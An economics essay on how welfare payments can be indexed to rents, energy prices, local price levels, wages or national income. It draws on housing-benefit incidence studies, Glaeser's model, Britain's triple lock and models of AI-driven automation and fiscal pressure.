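The American Housing Choice Voucher programme sets the tenant's contribution and lets the government's payment vary. A household normally pays about 30 percent of its income, after some deductions, towards rent and utilities. The voucher covers the rest, up to a local ceiling.

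Local housing authorities usually set the ceiling between 90 and 110 percent of the Fair Market Rent, a federal estimate of the 40th percentile of local rents, including utilities, among recent movers. The programme therefore bases the ceiling on new lettings and the payment on the tenant's actual rent, a combination that roughly suits both movers and people who stay. In some metropolitan areas the ceiling varies by postcode, because a single figure would exclude tenants from more expensive neighbourhoods.

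Suppose a household has $600 in cash and no deductions, so it contributes $180 toward a $400 rent and the voucher pays the other $220. If the rent doubles to $800 and the ceiling rises enough to cover it, the voucher pays $620 and the household still contributes $180. If the ceiling rises to only $700, the household pays $280.

Vouchers protect the people who have them very well against rising rents, but only about a quarter of eligible households get any federal help with rent. Congress sets a fixed budget each year and doesn't guarantee a voucher to everyone who qualifies, so higher rents lead to longer waiting lists unless Congress adds money. For example, $22 million a month pays for 100,000 vouchers of $220 but only about 35,500 of $620.

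The same can happen to people who already have help. In March 2025 the federal housing department warned local authorities that the money for emergency vouchers, which then housed about 60,000 households, would probably run out in 2026. Congress created the vouchers during the pandemic and meant the programme to last until 2030, but rising rents used up the money faster. Indexing each recipient's support well doesn't help much if the programme's total budget isn't indexed too.

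### The case against adjusting for local prices

Some economists doubt that a government should pay more where prices are higher. Glaeser (1996), in *Should Transfer Payments Be Indexed to Local Price Levels?*, points out that people can move. If an expensive city offered a worse life than a cheap town, people would leave until rents fell. Those who stay must be getting something for the higher rent, such as better weather, schools or jobs. Equally poor people should then be about as well off in both places, so fairness is no reason to pay the city household more. A dollar also buys less in the city, so sending it there achieves less.

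Glaeser nevertheless finds a possible reason for a partial adjustment. Two people can be equally well off and still benefit differently from an extra dollar. A simplified version, which leaves out migration, shows how this works. Suppose a household spends *Y* where the price level is *P* and also enjoys local advantages *A*:

$$U=\frac{(Y/P)^{1-\sigma}}{1-\sigma}+A$$

where σ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value (economists call it relative risk aversion). One more dollar adds

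$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial Y}=P^{\sigma-1}\,Y^{-\sigma}$$

A government that wants the most satisfaction from its budget makes the satisfaction from an extra dollar equal everywhere, which requires income *Y* to be proportional to prices *P* raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. When σ is 1, the power is zero and the government shouldn't adjust for prices. City households need money more because they can afford less, but each dollar also buys less, and the two effects cancel out. When σ is 2, the power is one half, so 1 percent higher prices justify about 0.5 percent more income.

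Glaeser's fuller model also accounts for how readily people move for higher payments and whether a place's advantages make extra money more or less useful. With the values Glaeser considers most plausible, transfers to people who get two-thirds of their income from them should be 0.5 percent higher where local prices are 1 percent higher. American cash welfare at the time varied more than that between areas. Applying the 0.5 to the example, with the same total budget, gives about $1,261 in the city and $1,059 in the town, roughly halfway between the national rule and full local adjustment.

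The argument is fairly strong for long-standing differences between places, but weaker when rents double after someone has settled somewhere. A disabled person who depends on a sister nearby can't easily leave, and neither can a parent who shares custody. Moving also takes a deposit, which someone living on $1,000 a month may never save. Rents can settle even if only some people are willing to move, and the rest can end up much worse off than before.

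A tenant's rent may also rise because of benefits that go to other people. If AI companies attract highly paid engineers to a city, the engineers have good reason to pay higher rents for access to those jobs, but a retired bus driver on the same street faces the same increase and doesn't have one of the jobs.

For people who can't move to a cheaper home, even Glaeser's test supports full adjustment. Under the national rule, the city household has $360 left after rent and the town household has $760. If satisfaction depends on the logarithm of what is left, as in the earlier calculation for people who can't work, an extra dollar is worth 2.1 times as much to the city household. To make it worth the same to both, the government has to leave them with the same amount after rent. With the same total budget, that means paying the city household $1,360 and the town household $960.

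A government can't realistically test every recipient's ability to move. It could pay the full local element to pensioners, disabled people and families with children in school, and offer everyone else a moving grant before it starts to reduce their support. Some people would be put in the wrong group, but applying a single rule to everyone would also lead to mistakes, which cost $200 a month in the example.

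### Three ways to help with energy bills

Energy costs the scenario's recipient $100 a month at first and $140 after ten years. Unlike rent, the bill depends on how much the household uses, which can differ widely between homes of the same size. Suppose one recipient lives in a well-insulated flat and spends $60 a month at the old prices, while another lives in a draughty house and spends $140. When energy prices rise 40 percent, their bills go up to $84 and $196.

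A government could add a separate energy element to the payment and raise it with energy prices. If prices rose 40 percent, an element that started at $100 would go up by $40 for both households. The government could instead take a percentage off the bill, and a 28.6 percent discount would cancel the same price rise. It could also have suppliers sell a first block of energy at a lower price and charge the new price for the rest. In this example, the block would be the amount of energy that used to cost $100.

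| | Flat: gain or loss | House: gain or loss | Cost of helping both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | −$24 | −$56 | $0 |
| Energy element, up $40 | +$16 | −$16 | $80 |
| Discount of 28.6 percent | $0 | $0 | $80 |
| First $100 worth at the old price | $0 | −$16 | $64 |

The discount fully protects both households as long as they use the same amount of energy as before. But it returns the price of every unit to its old level, so neither household has a new reason to save energy, and the programme's cost grows if they use more. With the energy element, someone who turns the heating down keeps the full $1.40 for each unit that used to cost $1. This encourages people to save energy, but it works less well for a tenant who is already cold and whose landlord won't insulate the house.

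The low-priced block is a compromise. The household in the house uses more than the block and pays the new price for its last units, so it still saves money by using less, and the block is worth the same to it as $40 in cash. The household in the flat never uses more than the block, so it pays the old price for everything. A block for each home also favours people who live alone, because a family of five gets no more cheap energy than a single person. The agency can adjust for household size only if it knows how many people each meter serves.

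Governments use all three in various forms. Germany pays reasonable heating costs along with the rent but leaves electricity in the standard amount. A long-standing South African scheme gives poor households a first block of electricity free, typically 50 kilowatt-hours a month. In the winter of 2025–26, Britain's Warm Home Discount took £150 off the electricity bills of many low-income households. Though called a discount, it works more like the energy element, because the £150 doesn't depend on how much electricity a household uses.

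Energy prices can jump in a month. A percentage discount or a low-priced block helps as soon as they do, while an indexed element rises only at the next adjustment. However, neither the discount nor the block helps tenants whose heating is included in the rent, since they have no bill to reduce. For a long rise in prices like the one in the scenario, an energy element probably works well enough, with extra help for people in homes that are expensive to heat.

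### Belgium's health index

Since 1994, Belgium has tied pensions, benefits and most wages to its health index, which is the CPI without tobacco, alcohol, petrol and diesel. The index still includes gas, electricity and heating oil. The government averages it over four months and normally raises benefits by 2 percent each time the average passes a set threshold.

Excluding petrol from the index suits recipients who don't drive. Suppose petrol rises by 37.4 percent in a year, as it did in the United States in the year to October 2026, and everything else rises by 2.5 percent. A recipient who spends 4 percent of a $1,000 payment on petrol then needs $1,039 to buy the same things, but an index without petrol raises the payment only to $1,025. A recipient without a car needs $1,025, so an index with petrol would overpay them by $14.

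For drivers, how long the price rise lasts matters more than its size. If petrol returns to its old price the next year, the driver's shortfall disappears, and leaving petrol out of the index has saved the government from raising payments and then cutting them. If petrol stays expensive, the driver remains $14 a month short, and no later adjustment makes up the difference. The lasting shortfall is hardest on people in rural areas with few buses, who may have to drive to a doctor or a job interview.

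Leaving out these goods also lets the government raise taxes on fuel, alcohol and tobacco without automatically raising wages and benefits. This was a large part of the exclusion's appeal in Belgium, where higher oil prices would otherwise have directly raised employers' wage costs. Because pensions follow the same index as wages, pensioners bear the cost of the exclusion, even though the concern about wages has little to do with what they can afford.

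## When the dear good cannot be produced

Rents in a crowded city can stay high for much longer than petrol prices, because nobody can make more land there. If recipients get larger payments to compensate, landlords can take some of the money by raising rents again. This is a common objection to compensation, but how much landlords gain varies a great deal from one programme to another.

### A city with a fixed housing stock

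Suppose a city has 100,000 square metres of rented housing and can't build more. The housing rents for $10 per square metre a month, so tenants spend $1 million a month. Recipients pay 30 percent of that and other tenants pay the rest. Each household has a set rent budget and takes as much space as the budget buys. The other tenants then get richer and increase their rent spending by 20 percent, from $700,000 to $840,000.

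If the government freezes recipients' rent budgets at $300,000, total spending is $1.14 million and rent rises 14 percent, to $11.40. If their budgets follow rents, recipients can always afford their old 30,000 square metres, and the new rent *P* has to satisfy

$$100{,}000\,P=30{,}000\,P+840{,}000\quad\Rightarrow\quad P=12$$

| | Before | Budgets frozen | Budgets follow rents |
|---|---|---|---|
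| Rent per square metre | $10.00 | $11.40 | $12.00 |
| Recipients' rent spending | $300,000 | $300,000 | $360,000 |
| Recipients' housing (square metres) | 30,000 | 26,316 | 30,000 |
| Other tenants' housing (square metres) | 70,000 | 73,684 | 70,000 |

With frozen budgets, recipients lose about 12 percent of their housing. Indexing prevents this at a cost of $60,000 a month. About $16,000 of that covers higher rent on space recipients would have had anyway, and the other $44,000 pays for the space they would have lost. Landlords collect the whole $60,000 without providing any more housing, and recipients keep space that other tenants would have taken. Indexing accounts for $0.60 of the $2 increase in rent, and the other $1.40 would have happened without it.

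A yearly adjustment reaches the same result in steps. Rents first rise by 14 percent. Payments follow a year later, which adds 0.3 × 14, or 4.2 points, to rents. The next adjustment adds 1.26 points, and so on. With *r* as recipients' share of rent spending and *g* as the growth in other tenants' spending, the total rise is

$$(1-r)\,g\,(1+r+r^2+\dots)=(1-r)\,g\cdot\frac{1}{1-r}=g$$

or 20 percent here. The steps shrink only if *r* is below one. If everyone is a recipient and pays rent entirely out of the payment, a 10 percent increase for everybody raises rents by 10 percent and leaves each household with the same space as before. The index then records the 10 percent rise, the government raises payments again, and rents go up by another 10 percent. Payments can change how people share a fixed stock, but they can't give everyone a larger share.

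A basic income paid to everyone can still help poorer tenants if richer ones pay for it through taxes, because the tax also reduces what richer tenants can spend on rent. Song works out what such a transfer does to rents in the model used earlier to ask when automation raises them. If ψ is the part of an extra dollar that a person spends on the fixed good, moving ε dollars from a taxpayer *T* to a recipient *R* changes its price *p* by

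$$\frac{dp}{d\varepsilon}=\frac{\psi_R-\psi_T}{D}$$

where *D* is a positive number that allows for landlords spending some of their extra rent on housing themselves. If both people would spend 30 cents of an extra dollar on housing, the transfer doesn't change rents at all, even though the supply is fixed. Rents rise if the recipient would spend 40 cents and the taxpayer 20. In the city above, if the other tenants pay for the indexing and cut their rent spending by a quarter of the extra tax, rents rise by 18 percent instead of 20, and recipients still keep all their space.

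### How much of a housing benefit landlords keep

Estimates of how much of an increase in housing benefit goes to landlords range from almost nothing to nearly four-fifths. If each extra dollar of support raises a tenant's rent by *k* dollars, closing a $100 shortfall costs $100/(1 − *k*). That is $111 if landlords take 10 percent and $455 if they take 78 percent, so whether a government can afford to index rent support depends largely on the share landlords take.

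The 78 percent comes from France, which in the early 1990s extended housing benefit to all low-income households, including students. *Are housing benefit an effective way to redistribute income?* (Fack, 2006) found that an additional euro of benefit raised new claimants' rent by 78 cents. Fack compared how rents changed for the poorest quarter of households and for the next quarter, as explained in *The Long-Term Impact of Housing Subsidies on the Rental Sector* (Grislain-Letrémy and Trevien, 2022). The reform also brought new tenants into the market, because students used the money to leave their parents' homes, and the supply of housing did not keep up.

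Estimates of how much of a cut in British housing benefit falls on landlords differ widely. In 1996 and 1997 the government cut the maximum benefit for new claimants only. *The incidence of UK housing benefit* (Gibbons and Manning, 2006) compares them with existing claimants. Benefits fell by 10 to 15 percent and rents by 6 to 11 percent, which implies that landlords bore between 60 percent and two-thirds of the cut.

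*The curious incidence of rent subsidies* (Brewer, Browne and colleagues, 2019) studied the cuts of 2011 and 2012, which included the move from the median rent to the 30th percentile. The cuts reached existing claimants in different months, depending on when their claims had begun, so otherwise similar tenants received different benefits at the same time. In a sample of about 240,000 recipients, the cuts reduced benefits by £8.31 a week and rents by only £0.73. Tenants therefore bore about 90 percent of the loss, though the data are compatible with landlords bearing anywhere from none to a quarter of it. The result for new claimants was similar.

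For two groups in the same data, landlords bore more of the loss, as they did in the 1990s. Single people aged 25 to 34 lost about £13 a week when the government began paying only for a room in a shared home instead of a one-bedroom flat. Their landlords bore 36 percent of that loss. For large families who lost the rate for a five-bedroom home, landlords bore 40 percent. Brewer and colleagues think these tenants could give up some housing fairly easily, which forced landlords to lower rents. The young single people did become 17 percentage points more likely to live in shared accommodation. The cuts of the 1990s also affected people with high rents for their household size and area, which may explain why landlords lost more then.

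Finnish evidence supports this explanation. Eerola, Lyytikäinen and colleagues (2024), in *The Incidence of Rent Subsidies*, found that large increases in housing allowances had little or no effect on recipients' rents relative to those of other homes, and that recipients mostly didn't change their housing. An earlier version, *The incidence of housing allowances*, used records of every recipient and dated the reform that raised the allowances to 2015. Eerola and colleagues conclude that support can reach tenants even where housing is scarce, as long as tenants don't use it to compete for better homes.

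Landlords can also charge more when they know what the government will pay. Since American vouchers cover rent increases up to a ceiling, most voucher holders have little reason to object or move. Collinson and Ganong (2018), in *How Do Changes in Housing Voucher Design Affect Rent and Neighborhood Quality?*, studied a 2005 update of the government's rent estimates with new census data. Ceilings jumped in some counties and fell in others, partly because the old estimates had been wrong. A $1 increase in the ceiling raised voucher rents by 46 cents over six years but improved the measured quality of homes and neighbourhoods by only 5 cents.

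An earlier increase in 39 metropolitan areas gave almost the same figure, 47 cents. A large survey of tenants from that period showed no significant improvement in problems such as mould, broken heating and cockroaches. But Collinson and Ganong found that the 2005 change raised rents by only 15 cents in homes that voucher holders occupied throughout. Local officials have to check that rents are reasonable, which is probably easier when they know what the same home cost before.

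According to IPP's *Housing benefits*, landlords in France can easily identify some claimants, especially students, and most landlords receive the benefit directly. In Britain, four-fifths of the claimants Brewer and colleagues studied received the money themselves. A general cash payment should give landlords even less opportunity to raise rents, because a tenant who finds a cheaper home keeps the difference.

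Rents also depend on supply, which can change over time. Eriksen and Ross (2015), in *Housing Vouchers and the Price of Rental Housing*, followed 8,388 American homes while the number of vouchers grew by an average of 18 percent between 2000 and 2002. Average rents hardly changed. Rents near the voucher ceiling rose by about $5 a month and those well below it fell by about $13, which suggests that recipients left the cheapest homes for better ones. Rents rose most for homes near the ceiling in cities where supply responds little to demand.

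Grislain-Letrémy and Trevien looked for longer-lasting effects by comparing French towns just below and above 100,000 inhabitants, because tenants in the larger towns generally get €15 to €40 a month more in housing benefit. The extra benefit still raised rents for homes with three or more rooms between 2000 and 2016, with no increase in supply. For one- and two-room homes, the effect on rents faded after the late 1990s, and builders added one-room flats. Small flats in French towns may therefore stay scarce for only a few years.

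Most of these studies would miss a rent increase that affected all tenants. In the city with a fixed stock, indexing adds 60 cents per square metre to every tenant's rent, so comparing recipients with other tenants would show no effect. This makes the low Finnish estimate less reassuring than it looks. Brewer and colleagues partly avoid the problem because their results for new claimants don't depend on a comparison group, but those results cover only the short run. In an older American study, Scott Susin attributed a 16 percent rise in unsubsidised tenants' rents in the poorest neighbourhoods to vouchers. Eriksen and Ross explain that critics suspected other differences between cities had caused much of the rise.

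An indexed payment that keeps pace with rents mainly lets recipients stay where they are. That is closer to the Finnish and recent British cases than to the French reform, which enabled many people to rent a home for the first time. Landlords' share is therefore probably well below 78 percent, at least where housing markets aren't very tight. The public cost still rises with rents. Fetzer points out in *Housing insecurity and homelessness* that when British housing benefit was linked to local rents, rent increases directly affected public spending.

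### Positional goods

More building can add floor space, but it can't put everyone in the best tenth of neighbourhoods. A home there is partly a positional good, which people value partly because others have less of it or cannot have it. The economist Fred Hirsch argued in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that competition for such goods intensifies as societies get richer. People who have enough ordinary goods spend more on getting ahead of one another, like spectators who all stand on tiptoe and see no better than before.

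Suppose 100 homes lie close to a city's best school, and the rent settles at $1,500 a month because 100 families will pay that much. If the government gives every interested family $200 a month and they all put it towards these homes, the rent rises to $1,700 and the same 100 families live there. If it gives the $200 only to families on income support, some of them get in, but they displace an equal number of other families.

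Some positional purchases, such as designer watches, give the buyer little besides status. A payment meant to protect a recipient's standard of living needn't rise when they become more expensive. A home within reach of work is different, because the recipient would need it even if it conferred no status. Rich buyers may bid up the price of both, so an agency can't decide whether to compensate for a price rise by looking at its cause. It has to consider what recipients lose if they go without.

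In his work on poverty, Amartya Sen similarly argued that taking part in the life of a society can require more goods as other people get richer, even if taking part means the same thing as before. In one of his examples, a child needs a television to follow lessons that assume every family has one. The need for a television depends on what other families own, but a child who can't follow the lessons is deprived in an absolute sense.

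A fixed-basket index doesn't capture the cost of a new good that becomes a necessity. Suppose banks, clinics and job centres close their telephone lines because nearly everyone uses a $20 AI assistant. A recipient who gets $1,000 and never had an assistant now needs another $20, or 2 percent, although no price in the old basket has changed. The agency would have to add the assistant to the basket as a necessity and raise the payment by its full cost. The usual theory of new goods treats the assistant's arrival as a benefit to the recipient, which would lower the payment instead.

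Access to jobs and schools is only partly positional, since a city can improve its other schools or run faster buses to jobs. A housing programme can also change who gets into better areas. In 2011, housing authorities in Dallas replaced a single rent ceiling for vouchers with one for each ZIP code, higher in expensive areas and lower in cheap ones. Collinson and Ganong compared Dallas with neighbouring Fort Worth and found that the change led to new leases in noticeably better neighbourhoods, by 0.23 standard deviations on an index of crime, test scores, poverty and similar measures. The change had no net cost, because savings in cheap areas offset higher rents elsewhere.

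A federal evaluation of such ceilings, summarised by APPAM, the American association for public policy research, also found that more households moved to better areas, especially those with children, without extra public spending. How much the programme spends per recipient therefore seems to matter less than where recipients can use the money. However, unless builders add homes in good areas, every home a voucher holder rents there is one that another family can't rent.

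### More building

If the city can build 5 percent more space after all, and recipients' budgets follow rents, the rent rises to $11.20 instead of $12, and indexing costs $36,000 a month instead of $60,000. Preventing any rise in rents would take 14 percent more space. Of the remedies here, only building lets recipients keep their homes without leaving other tenants with less.

*The Impact of New Housing Supply on the Distribution of Rents* (Mense 2025) estimates how quickly this works, using construction delays caused by bad weather in Germany. A 1 percent increase in a year's new housing lowers average local rents by about 0.2 percent, with somewhat weaker effects on the cheapest homes. In a city that usually completes 1,000 homes a year, a 1 percent increase is ten homes. If the city has 100,000 homes in all, the effect is more than ten times what the fixed-stock calculation would suggest.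 Each further ten homes may not lower rents as much, because rents may depend mainly on how many homes are available at the moment.

Subsidised building may add less housing than it appears to. American research reviewed by Grislain-Letrémy and Trevien finds that subsidised low-income housing largely replaces homes that private builders would have supplied. Where land or planning rules limit how many homes can be built, a subsidy can change who builds them without adding many more.

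### Taxing land and energy

When the stock is fixed, a government can recover the cost of indexing by taxing the landlords who gain from it. Total rents in the example rise by $200,000 a month and indexing costs $60,000, so a 30 percent tax on the increase would pay for it. Landlords can't pass the tax on to tenants, because they already charge as much as tenants will pay and nobody can move the land elsewhere. Korinek and Stiglitz use the same reasoning to support the land tax they propose.

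Paying the revenue out equally gives people without land something like a share in it. In Song's model, once spending on automated goods has settled, a group's share of the fixed good is

$$u=(1-\delta)\,\mu+\delta\,\epsilon$$

where μ is the group's share of purchasing power from other sources, ε is its share of land ownership, and δ is the part of the remaining spending that goes on the fixed good. Suppose δ is 0.3 and recipients are a fifth of the population, with 5 percent of other purchasing power and no land. They get 3.5 percent of the housing. If the government collects all land rent and divides it equally, they get 9.5 percent.

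Such a policy could hurt people who own land but have little else, such as a widow with a small pension and a valuable house. Song measures inequality in access on a scale where zero means equal access. In one simulation, dividing land equally cuts inequality from 0.23 to 0.12 when the rich own most of the land. When land ownership exactly offsets other differences in wealth, the same policy raises inequality from 0 to 0.12. Letting poor owners postpone the tax until they sell would avoid most of the immediate hardship.

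Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, survey the case for and against relying on such taxes once AI can do every economically valuable task. AI needs land for data centres and factories, and owners can move capital abroad to avoid a tax but not land. Electricity use is also easy to measure with existing meters. Against these taxes, they cite Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel's argument that natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, a share that has stayed roughly flat and may take a long time to grow. The value of land is also hard to separate from that of the buildings on it.

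That 5 percent limits how much the tax can raise. For a household with an income of $4,000 a month, it comes to $200, about enough to cover the recipient's rent increase in the ten-year scenario, but only if the tax takes all land income. If only one household in five received the money, each would get $1,000 a month. Land's share of national income could also grow faster than it has in the past. If half of rent pays for land and the scenario's 50 percent rent increase all goes to landowners, land income doubles while national income per head grows by 40 percent. With a constant population, land's share would then rise from 5 percent to about 7 percent.

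Growiec and colleagues expect land and energy taxes to reduce inequality less reliably than taxes on capital such as chips and robots. Their model includes neither land nor energy, so they base this ranking on an analogy with capital taxes. The ranking seems reasonable for financing a large basic income, since most income would eventually go to the owners of machines. A programme that only covers rising rents can rely more on land taxes, because its cost and the revenue from those taxes grow together.

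An energy tax suits that purpose less well because suppliers can pass at least some of it on. If a 10 percent tax raised prices by the full 10 percent, the recipient's original $100 bill would rise by $10. The average household, which spends 5 percent of $4,000 on energy, would pay $20 more. Sharing the households' tax equally would give each of them $20, leaving the recipient $10 ahead but someone in a draughty house with a $250 bill $5 behind. If data centres paid the tax too, the payout would be larger and both would do better.

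Governments could also tax the people whose rising incomes push rents up. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) model an economy in which wages grow fastest for workers who help build AI and fall for those it replaces. They propose taxing the first group to compensate the second, and also taxing profits if one company dominates AI. Early on, those profits are too small to pay for the compensation on their own. Their model has no housing. In the fixed-stock city, though, a tax that halved the growth in other tenants' rent spending would also halve the rise in rents under indexing, from 20 to 10 percent.

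### Providing homes directly

A city that already owns 30,000 square metres can let it to recipients at the old $10 rent, so they keep their space without a larger payment. Other tenants still spend $840,000 on the remaining 70,000 square metres, so private rents reach $12, as they do under indexing. Direct provision costs the city $60,000 a month in forgone rent, the same amount indexing would have cost, but the city keeps the rise in the value of the homes.

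A city that has to buy the homes saves money only if it buys before the price reflects higher rents. If homes sell for 200 months' rent, the 30,000 square metres cost $60 million before the rent increase and $72 million after it. Waiting until recipients are struggling costs an extra $12 million, most of it probably for land.

Low rents also have to reach the people who need them. *Hidden income* (Kluge, Kucsera and Lorenz, 2024) finds that Austrian tenants in council, cooperative and rent-regulated homes pay up to 30 percent less than they would on the free market. But even the richest households benefit, and tenants who pay market rents aren't systematically richer than those who don't. An Austrian-style system would leave many recipients dependent on cash payments while helping people who don't need it. But withdrawing cheap homes can do renters a lot of harm. *Housing affordability since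 1979* (Mulheirn, Browne and Tsoukalis, 2023) attributes all of the decline in affordability for British renters to shrinking support, in which it includes low social rents, rent controls and housing benefit.

With cash, recipients can choose a smaller home and spend the rest on something else, which they can't do with a subsidised tenancy. Song finds a similar trade-off for automated goods, where recipients do at least as well with cash as with goods of the same value, but providing the goods directly is the cheapest way to ensure that nobody falls below a set minimum. For housing, that favours direct provision mainly for people whom landlords turn away or who need an adapted home, since they may not find one they can afford even with a larger payment.

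## Linking payments to wages or national income

In the city with a fixed housing stock, recipients would also have kept their space if their incomes and rent budgets had grown by 20 percent, as other tenants' spending on rent did. A government can therefore protect them there by linking payments to other people's incomes instead of rents. When AI changes how income is divided between workers and owners, the payment depends heavily on whose incomes the government uses.

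### What each link promises

A government that links a payment to prices promises that the payment will keep buying the same things. If it links the payment to wages, it promises that recipients' incomes will grow as fast as workers' incomes. A link to national income per head gives recipients a share of all growth, including the part that goes to owners of capital and land. The table applies each link to a $1,000 payment in the ten-year scenario.

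| Link | Payment after ten years | Share of the old basket it buys (%) | Relative to wages (before = 100) | Relative to national income per head (before = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average prices, no floor | $955 | 82 | 91 | 68 |
| Recipients' own prices | $1,160 | 100 | 110 | 83 |
| Wages | $1,050 | 91 | 100 | 75 |
| National income per head | $1,400 | 121 | 133 | 100 |

Wages rise by 5 percent while the average household's prices fall by 4.5 percent, so official statistics would show real wages up by about 10 percent. A recipient whose payment is linked to wages also gets 5 percent more, but can buy 9 percent less than before because recipients' prices have risen by 16 percent.

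In more ordinary decades, wages grow faster than the prices any group faces, so payments linked to prices slowly fall relative to wages. If wages grow 1.5 percent a year faster than prices, a payment worth 25 percent of the average wage is worth 16 percent after thirty years. Britain stopped linking its basic pension to earnings in 1980. According to the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), the new state pension is back at 25 percent of mean full-time earnings, the share the basic pension had in 1980.

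The average wage can also rise without anyone getting a raise. Suppose 20 of 100 workers earn $2,000 a month and 80 earn $4,000, for an average of $3,600. If AI replaces the 20 lower-paid workers, the average among those still working rises to $4,000. A payment linked to the average then rises by 11 percent, although total wages have fallen by 11 percent. Britain saw a similar effect in summer 2021, when earnings growth looked unusually high because several million workers had been on furlough a year earlier, during the pandemic (Curtice and Clegg 2026, *What a ratchet!*). The government suspended the state pension's earnings link for a year.

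### Automation and the cost of benefits

Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, estimate how automation would affect government budgets in the European Union. Their model has two sectors, a market sector and tax-funded public services such as health and education. Production in each sector consists of many tasks, each accounting for an equal share of the cost. Machines can do a fraction *I* of a sector's tasks and only people can do the rest, so wages make up 1 − *I* of its costs.

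Write *c* for the cost of having a machine do a task and *W* for the wage cost of having a person do it. A unit of market output then costs

$$P_m=c^{\,I_m}\,W^{\,1-I_m}$$

Bastani and colleagues measure everything in units of market output, so this price is always 1, and the wage must be

$$W=c^{-I_m/(1-I_m)}$$

In the EU calibration, *c* is about 0.90, and a machine initially does a task for 20 percent less than a person. When machines take over more tasks, costs fall, and firms compete for workers until higher wages use up the saving. This result holds only if firms can rent as many machines as they want at an unchanged world price.

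In the benchmark scenario, the machines' share of tasks rises from 53.9 to 58.9 percent in the market sector and from 22.4 to 24.9 percent in public services. Real output grows by about 12 percent and capital income by 23 percent, but wages by only 2.8 percent. Because EU governments tax labour income at about 37 percent and capital income at about 20 percent, their revenue grows more slowly than the economy. The deficit rises by 0.87 percentage points of value added (roughly the size of the economy before consumption taxes) if public services expand with demand, but falls by 1.54 points if governments hold services fixed.

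Those figures assume that cash benefits grow as fast as value added, as they would under a national-income link. In an extension, Bastani and colleagues link benefits to prices or wages instead. Cash benefits start at 17.6 percent of value added. If benefits grow at the rate *b* and value added at the rate *y*, their new share is

$$17.6\times\frac{1+b}{1+y}$$

where *y* is 12.6 percent, measured in market goods. The last column below combines the change in this share with the 0.87-point increase in the deficit when public services follow demand.

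| Benefits linked to | Growth in benefits (%) | New share of value added (%) | Change in share (points) | Change in deficit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value added | 12.6 | 17.6 | 0 | +0.9 |
| Wages | 2.8 | 16.1 | −1.5 | −0.7 |
| Prices | 0 | 15.6 | −2.0 | −1.1 |

Either of the slower links would save more than enough to pay for the growth in public services, but recipients' benefits would fall by 9 to 11 percent relative to value added.

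A government could also close the gap by raising taxes. Capital income makes up about 53 percent of value added after the change, so raising the tax rate on it from 19.6 to about 21.3 percent would cover the 0.87 points and let benefits keep up with the economy. The model doesn't include any side effects of this tax. Some owners would move their capital or invest less, so the necessary increase would probably be larger in practice.

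The choice of income measure depends on who owns the new machines. If foreign investors own all of them, residents' income grows only through wages, by about 1.5 percent in the model, while value added inside the country grows by more than 12 percent. A benefit linked to gross domestic product would then rise with profits that went abroad, so national income is the safer measure. With full foreign ownership, the deficit rises by 2.9 points if the government taxes only residents' capital income. If it taxes capital where firms use it, the deficit rises by 0.8 points when services follow demand and by 0.2 points when services stay fixed.

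### When wages fall first

The small wage gain depends on new machines arriving quickly. When Bastani and colleagues hold the amount of capital fixed, wages fall by 9 to 10 percent, because displaced workers compete for the remaining tasks and machines cost more to rent. A wage-linked payment of $1,000 would drop to about $900, while a price-linked one would stay at $1,000. Bastani and colleagues suggest reading the fixed-capital case as the short run and the benchmark as the long run, though they don't model the transition. A pure wage link could therefore cut payments in the years when the most people need them.

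The model has only one market good, so it leaves out the gap that opens in the ten-year scenario between average prices and the prices recipients pay. It also has no land, and all workers are alike and keep their jobs. Bastani and colleagues expect unemployment to lower tax receipts and raise benefit spending, so by leaving it out they probably understate the strain on budgets. The size of the automation shock is an illustrative assumption, not a forecast.

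### Britain's triple lock

Britain will apply several rules at once in April 2027. McFadden (2026), in *Statutory review of state pension and benefit rates*, announces that the state pension will rise by 3.9 percent, in line with earnings, and most working-age benefits by 3.5 percent, in line with the CPI. Rent support will stay frozen. The basic allowance in Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit for people of working age, follows a separate law and will rise faster than prices. A single person aged 25 or over will get about £219 more a year, £45 of it above inflation.

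The pension's rule is called the triple lock. Since 2012 the pension has risen each year by inflation, earnings growth or 2.5 percent, whichever is highest. When earnings fall behind and later catch up, the pension rises both times. Curtice and Clegg call this a ratchet, because later increases never give back the earlier gain. They prefer a "smoothed" earnings link, under which the pension *B* rises with prices when earnings lag and then waits for earnings to catch up:

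$$B_t=\max\bigl\{B_{t-1}(1+\pi_t),\; s\,W_t\bigr\}$$

Here π is inflation, *W* is average earnings and *s* is the pension's target share of average earnings. The government plans an adjusted triple lock from April 2030. It uses the same formula but replaces π with 2.5 percent whenever inflation is below that rate.

The wage fall in the fixed-capital model shows how much the choice matters. Suppose wages fall by 9.5 percent in one year, then rise the next year to 2.8 percent above their original level, while prices stay the same. The recovery would probably take much longer, but a two-year example makes the ratchet easy to see.

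| Rule | Start | After wages fall | After wages recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage link alone | $1,000 | $905 | $1,028 |
| Smoothed earnings link | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,028 |
| Adjusted triple lock | $1,000 | $1,025 | $1,051 |
| Present triple lock | $1,000 | $1,025 | $1,164 |

The current triple lock leaves the payment permanently 13 percent higher relative to wages. The adjusted version leaves it 2 percent higher, and only until earnings have grown enough to close the gap.

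Prices grew faster than earnings, or earnings grew by less than 2.5 percent, in eight of the triple lock's first fifteen years. Curtice and Clegg calculate that the basic pension is now 11 percent higher than it would be if it had been linked to earnings. The extra spending will reach £12.6 billion in 2029–30, or about £9 billion after allowing for income tax and lower means-tested benefits. Removing the ratchet but keeping the 2.5 percent minimum would have saved £6.5 billion of that. The original forecast of the extra cost was £5.2 billion, according to the Resolution Foundation's *The triple lock has been far more damaging than I ever feared*.

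Future costs are just as hard to predict because they depend on how much prices and earnings fluctuate. The IFS estimates that keeping the triple lock could add between £5 billion and £45 billion a year by 2050. Over fifty years, state pension spending would rise from 5 percent of GDP to about 9 percent with the triple lock, or to about 7 percent with an earnings link, according to Pensions Age's *State pension spending set to reach 9% of GDP in 50 years*. About half of the increase under the triple lock would therefore come from an ageing population.

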